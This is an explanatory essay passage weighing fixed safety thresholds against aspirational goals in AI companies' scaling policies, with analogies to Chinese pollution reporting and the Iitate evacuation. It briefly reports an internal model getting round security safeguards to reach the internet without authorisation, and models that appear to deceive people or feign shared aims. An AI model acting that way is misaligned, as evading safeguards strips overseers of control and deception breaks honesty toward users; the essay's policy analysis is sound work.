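Some people who helped build this system now doubt that fixed thresholds suit AI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the original policies as "forcing functions", meant to make companies work hard on protections because falling short would be embarrassing. He says this never required ironclad commitments. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

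Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that if reaching a threshold is expensive, a company has a reason not to declare that it has done so. Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but later came to support it, because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. They also note that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so its promise to pause was always weaker than many people believed.

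The incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed is real, and China's surplus of days just below the blue-sky cut-off is good evidence for it. China's response resembles what the sceptics want. In 2013 the government replaced the blue-sky count with average particle levels, and manipulation seemed at first to have largely stopped. But stations had begun reporting directly to the ministry the year before, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from dropping the threshold and how much from taking control of the measurements away from the cities. If most of it came from the change in control, AI companies could keep their thresholds and let somebody else declare when they have been crossed.

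Goals also work better for an average than for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to release a model. In March 2011, Japan had no preset level for ground contamination when officials had to decide whether people in Iitate should leave. They didn't order an evacuation until 22 April, six weeks after the accident began, partly because they first had to choose a number. Even an imperfect number chosen beforehand would have given them a starting point.

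Accidents may do more than thresholds to slow companies down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay was sensible, but a rule that takes effect only after an accident is adequate only if the first accident is small.

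*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a different doubt. Someone setting a threshold in 2020 might well have chosen a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause as if they had promised to. A sceptic could answer that the imagined threshold was a bad guess, and that people were right to ignore it once they knew more. Because nobody wrote the threshold down, we can't compare it with what companies do now, or tell whether they learned something or just got used to the danger.
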